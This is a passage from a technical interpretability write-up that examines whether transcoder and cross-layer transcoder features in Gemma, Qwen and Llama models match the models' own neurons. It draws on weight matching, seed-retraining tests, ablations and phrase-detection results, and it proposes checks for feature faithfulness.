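Another way to check faithfulness is to look for the transcoder's features in the model's own weights, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with neurons. In a gated MLP, a strongly active neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two read vectors if its activation is positive and to their difference if it is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, each with one read direction and one write direction.

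A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the experiment) with the direction a single neuron reads, and its decoder vector matches the direction the same neuron writes. These cut-offs are far above chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons per layer and a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions, so the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it.

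Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They describe all 13 as per-layer transcoders, but their list marks two as cross-layer. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of a dictionary of 262,000 features but 64% of all activations, because they fire much more often than other features. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 83% of activations.

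The paper's summary that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers depends on the cut-off and on which layers count as late. With a cut-off of 0.7 and an average over all layers in the second half of each model, the share ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 dictionaries and exceeded half in seven of them.

They also measured derivative alignment, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together. The other features therefore add almost nothing to how well the transcoder matches the MLP's response to small changes in its input.

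A feature with low derivative alignment can still be useful, because the measure counts every possible change to the input equally, including changes that never occur in text. Suppose ten equally active neurons have perpendicular read and write vectors, and the input varies only along the sum of the directions they read. One feature could then predict every change in the output that occurs in practice, but its derivative alignment would be 1/√10, or about 0.32.

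But 0.05 is much lower than that. By the same calculation, a dictionary that divided the active neurons into equal groups, with one feature per group, would score 0.05 only if each group had 400 neurons. The remaining features in real transcoders probably either summarise very large groups or miss much of what the neurons do. Part of the gap may also be because neuron features already cover the most active neurons.

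### Retraining with a different seed

If a feature reflects the model's own computation, it should reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the first.

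| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary of a million features therefore had only 22,000 that recurred, and about half of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary over 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features.

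The result depends heavily on how the transcoder works. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least about 54,000 recurring features did not copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which may matter a great deal for CLTs because the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained also use JumpReLU, with the same kind of tanh penalty. Neither paper reports a seed test on a CLT.

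Part of the instability in the TopK transcoders comes from incomplete training. The encoder vectors of features that did not copy a neuron still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of features that copied one had moved almost entirely away from theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they copied a neuron.

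The seed test can be too strict because feature vectors can retain some randomness from initialization. Suppose two runs each learn a feature that has a cosine of 0.8 with the same true direction, and the rest of each vector comes from a different initialization. The cosine between the two features is then about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the test counts neither as recurring. Comparing when the two features fire could show that they track the same thing.

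The encoder's initialization can also create alignment with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder vector at a neuron's direction, the share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's direction rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster. Dictionaries with very different features can therefore fit an MLP equally well, so a low loss can't show which one describes it best.

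### Arithmetic, phrases and the word "red"

Ablation gives a more direct test of whether neuron features matter to the model's behaviour. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a transcoder for that layer and selected the 87 features that write most strongly in the same directions as the neurons. Removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

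The main text attributes this drop to neuron features. According to the appendix, 63 of the 87 features closely matched one of the neurons, but removing these alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so the paper treats them as artefacts of incomplete training.

Removing the 24 weaker features along with the 63 main ones takes away 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 have some effect. They may act as a backup that matters only when the main features are gone. Alternatively, the model may still work after a small loss of signal in these directions but fail after a larger one. Either way, ablating only the 24 features isn't enough to dismiss them.

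Transcoders also reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately than neurons do and are much better at isolating particular phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and chose the single feature or neuron in the first six layers that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons.

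The neurons still distinguished test examples with the phrase from those without it quite accurately, but they did so by responding to something correlated with the phrase. Detection accuracy alone would therefore not have shown the difference. The advantage also varied with the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder.

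The clearest example of a useful non-neuron feature comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all "red". The decoder vector of one was close to

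0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + smaller contributions from two other neurons

This combination had a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Combining the neurons separates "red" from "transparent" because the colour neuron is active for only one of them. A *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder for the same layer copied the first neuron, including its response to "transparent".

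A search for the concept "red" would favour the combined feature, although the copied one corresponds more closely to a unit in the model. A feature's closeness to a neuron is evidence that it reflects the model's computation, but not that it represents the concept. The example covers one prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model uses such combinations as units.

Neurons are still worth including in a search for a concept. On 113 classification tasks, some about toxicity and sentiment, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in every model tested. If a toxicity feature copies a neuron, a researcher can study the neuron directly and avoid most questions about the dictionary.

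### Features that write to many layers

For CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski report only a preliminary result. They measured how much of each feature's writing goes to later layers:

later-layer share = sum of |d(ℓ)|² over later layers / sum of |d(ℓ)|² over all layers it writes to

In two small open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that wrote a larger share of their output to later layers had encoder vectors that matched their nearest neuron less closely. The correlation was between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the model and layer.

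They see this as a sign that the connections between layers don't reflect the original model's computation. That would fit the argument about shortcuts, since there is no reason to expect a feature that replaces several steps to resemble a neuron in the layer it reads from.

The same correlation could arise in a faithful CLT. A neuron writes to only one layer, so a feature that copies it should write mostly to that layer. If several layers build up a concept together, no single neuron shows the whole pattern, and a feature that captures it should write to many layers and match each neuron poorly. Ameisen and colleagues designed CLTs to merge this kind of repeated work.

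Suppose neurons in layers 5, 6 and 7 each read an insult direction, along with other things, and each write a third of the toxicity direction. A CLT feature in layer 5 that reads only the insult direction might have a cosine of 0.5 with what each neuron reads. It would fail the test for a neuron feature, although it accurately summarizes what the three neurons have in common.

The test from the Boolean model can distinguish between the two readings. A researcher removes layer 5's output from the residual stream before layer 6 reads it. If the neurons in layers 6 and 7 detect the insult independently, they still write their thirds of the toxicity direction. If they depend on an intermediate result from layer 5, they stop writing them, and the CLT feature has merged sequential steps of the model's computation. Correlations between weights can't distinguish between these cases, and Shabalin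 and Piotrowski draw no firm conclusion about CLTs.

### Checking a match in a second dictionary

Every dictionary has a feature that best matches a given concept direction, so finding a good match in each of two runs doesn't mean that both runs found the same feature. Suppose the best toxicity features in two runs have cosines of 0.6 and 0.55 with the toxicity direction. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are orthogonal to each other, the cosine between the features is only 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The features then share only part of the toxicity direction and may fire on quite different texts.

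The researcher therefore has to look for the first feature itself in the second run, comparing its encoder vector, its decoder vectors and the texts on which it fires. If nothing similar appears, the feature reflects that dictionary more than the model, and the claim that the model has a unit corresponding to it fails. The toxicity direction may still be real, because the researcher estimated it from the model's own activations without using either dictionary.

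A group of features may pass this test even if its individual features don't. One run might divide toxicity into slurs and threats, while another divides it by severity. If both groups fire on the same texts and contribute similar amounts to the toxicity score, that is evidence for a shared representation of toxicity, but not for either way of dividing it.

For a CLT, the second run means retraining the whole dictionary, because its layers must be trained together. If that requires too much compute, a published set of per-layer transcoders for the same model is a partial substitute. A feature that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one seed or one design. Its absence from the per-layer transcoders is harder to interpret, because they may have split it into copies across several layers.

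A feature that recurs across training runs may still be an artefact. Two runs with different seeds share their training texts and sparsity penalty, so both may learn the same feature for a copied passage or the same shortcut past an intermediate step. Training the second dictionary on different texts, with duplicates removed, would show whether a toxicity feature depends on a few copied posts. Finding a shortcut would still require intervening on the original model between the layers that the feature connects.
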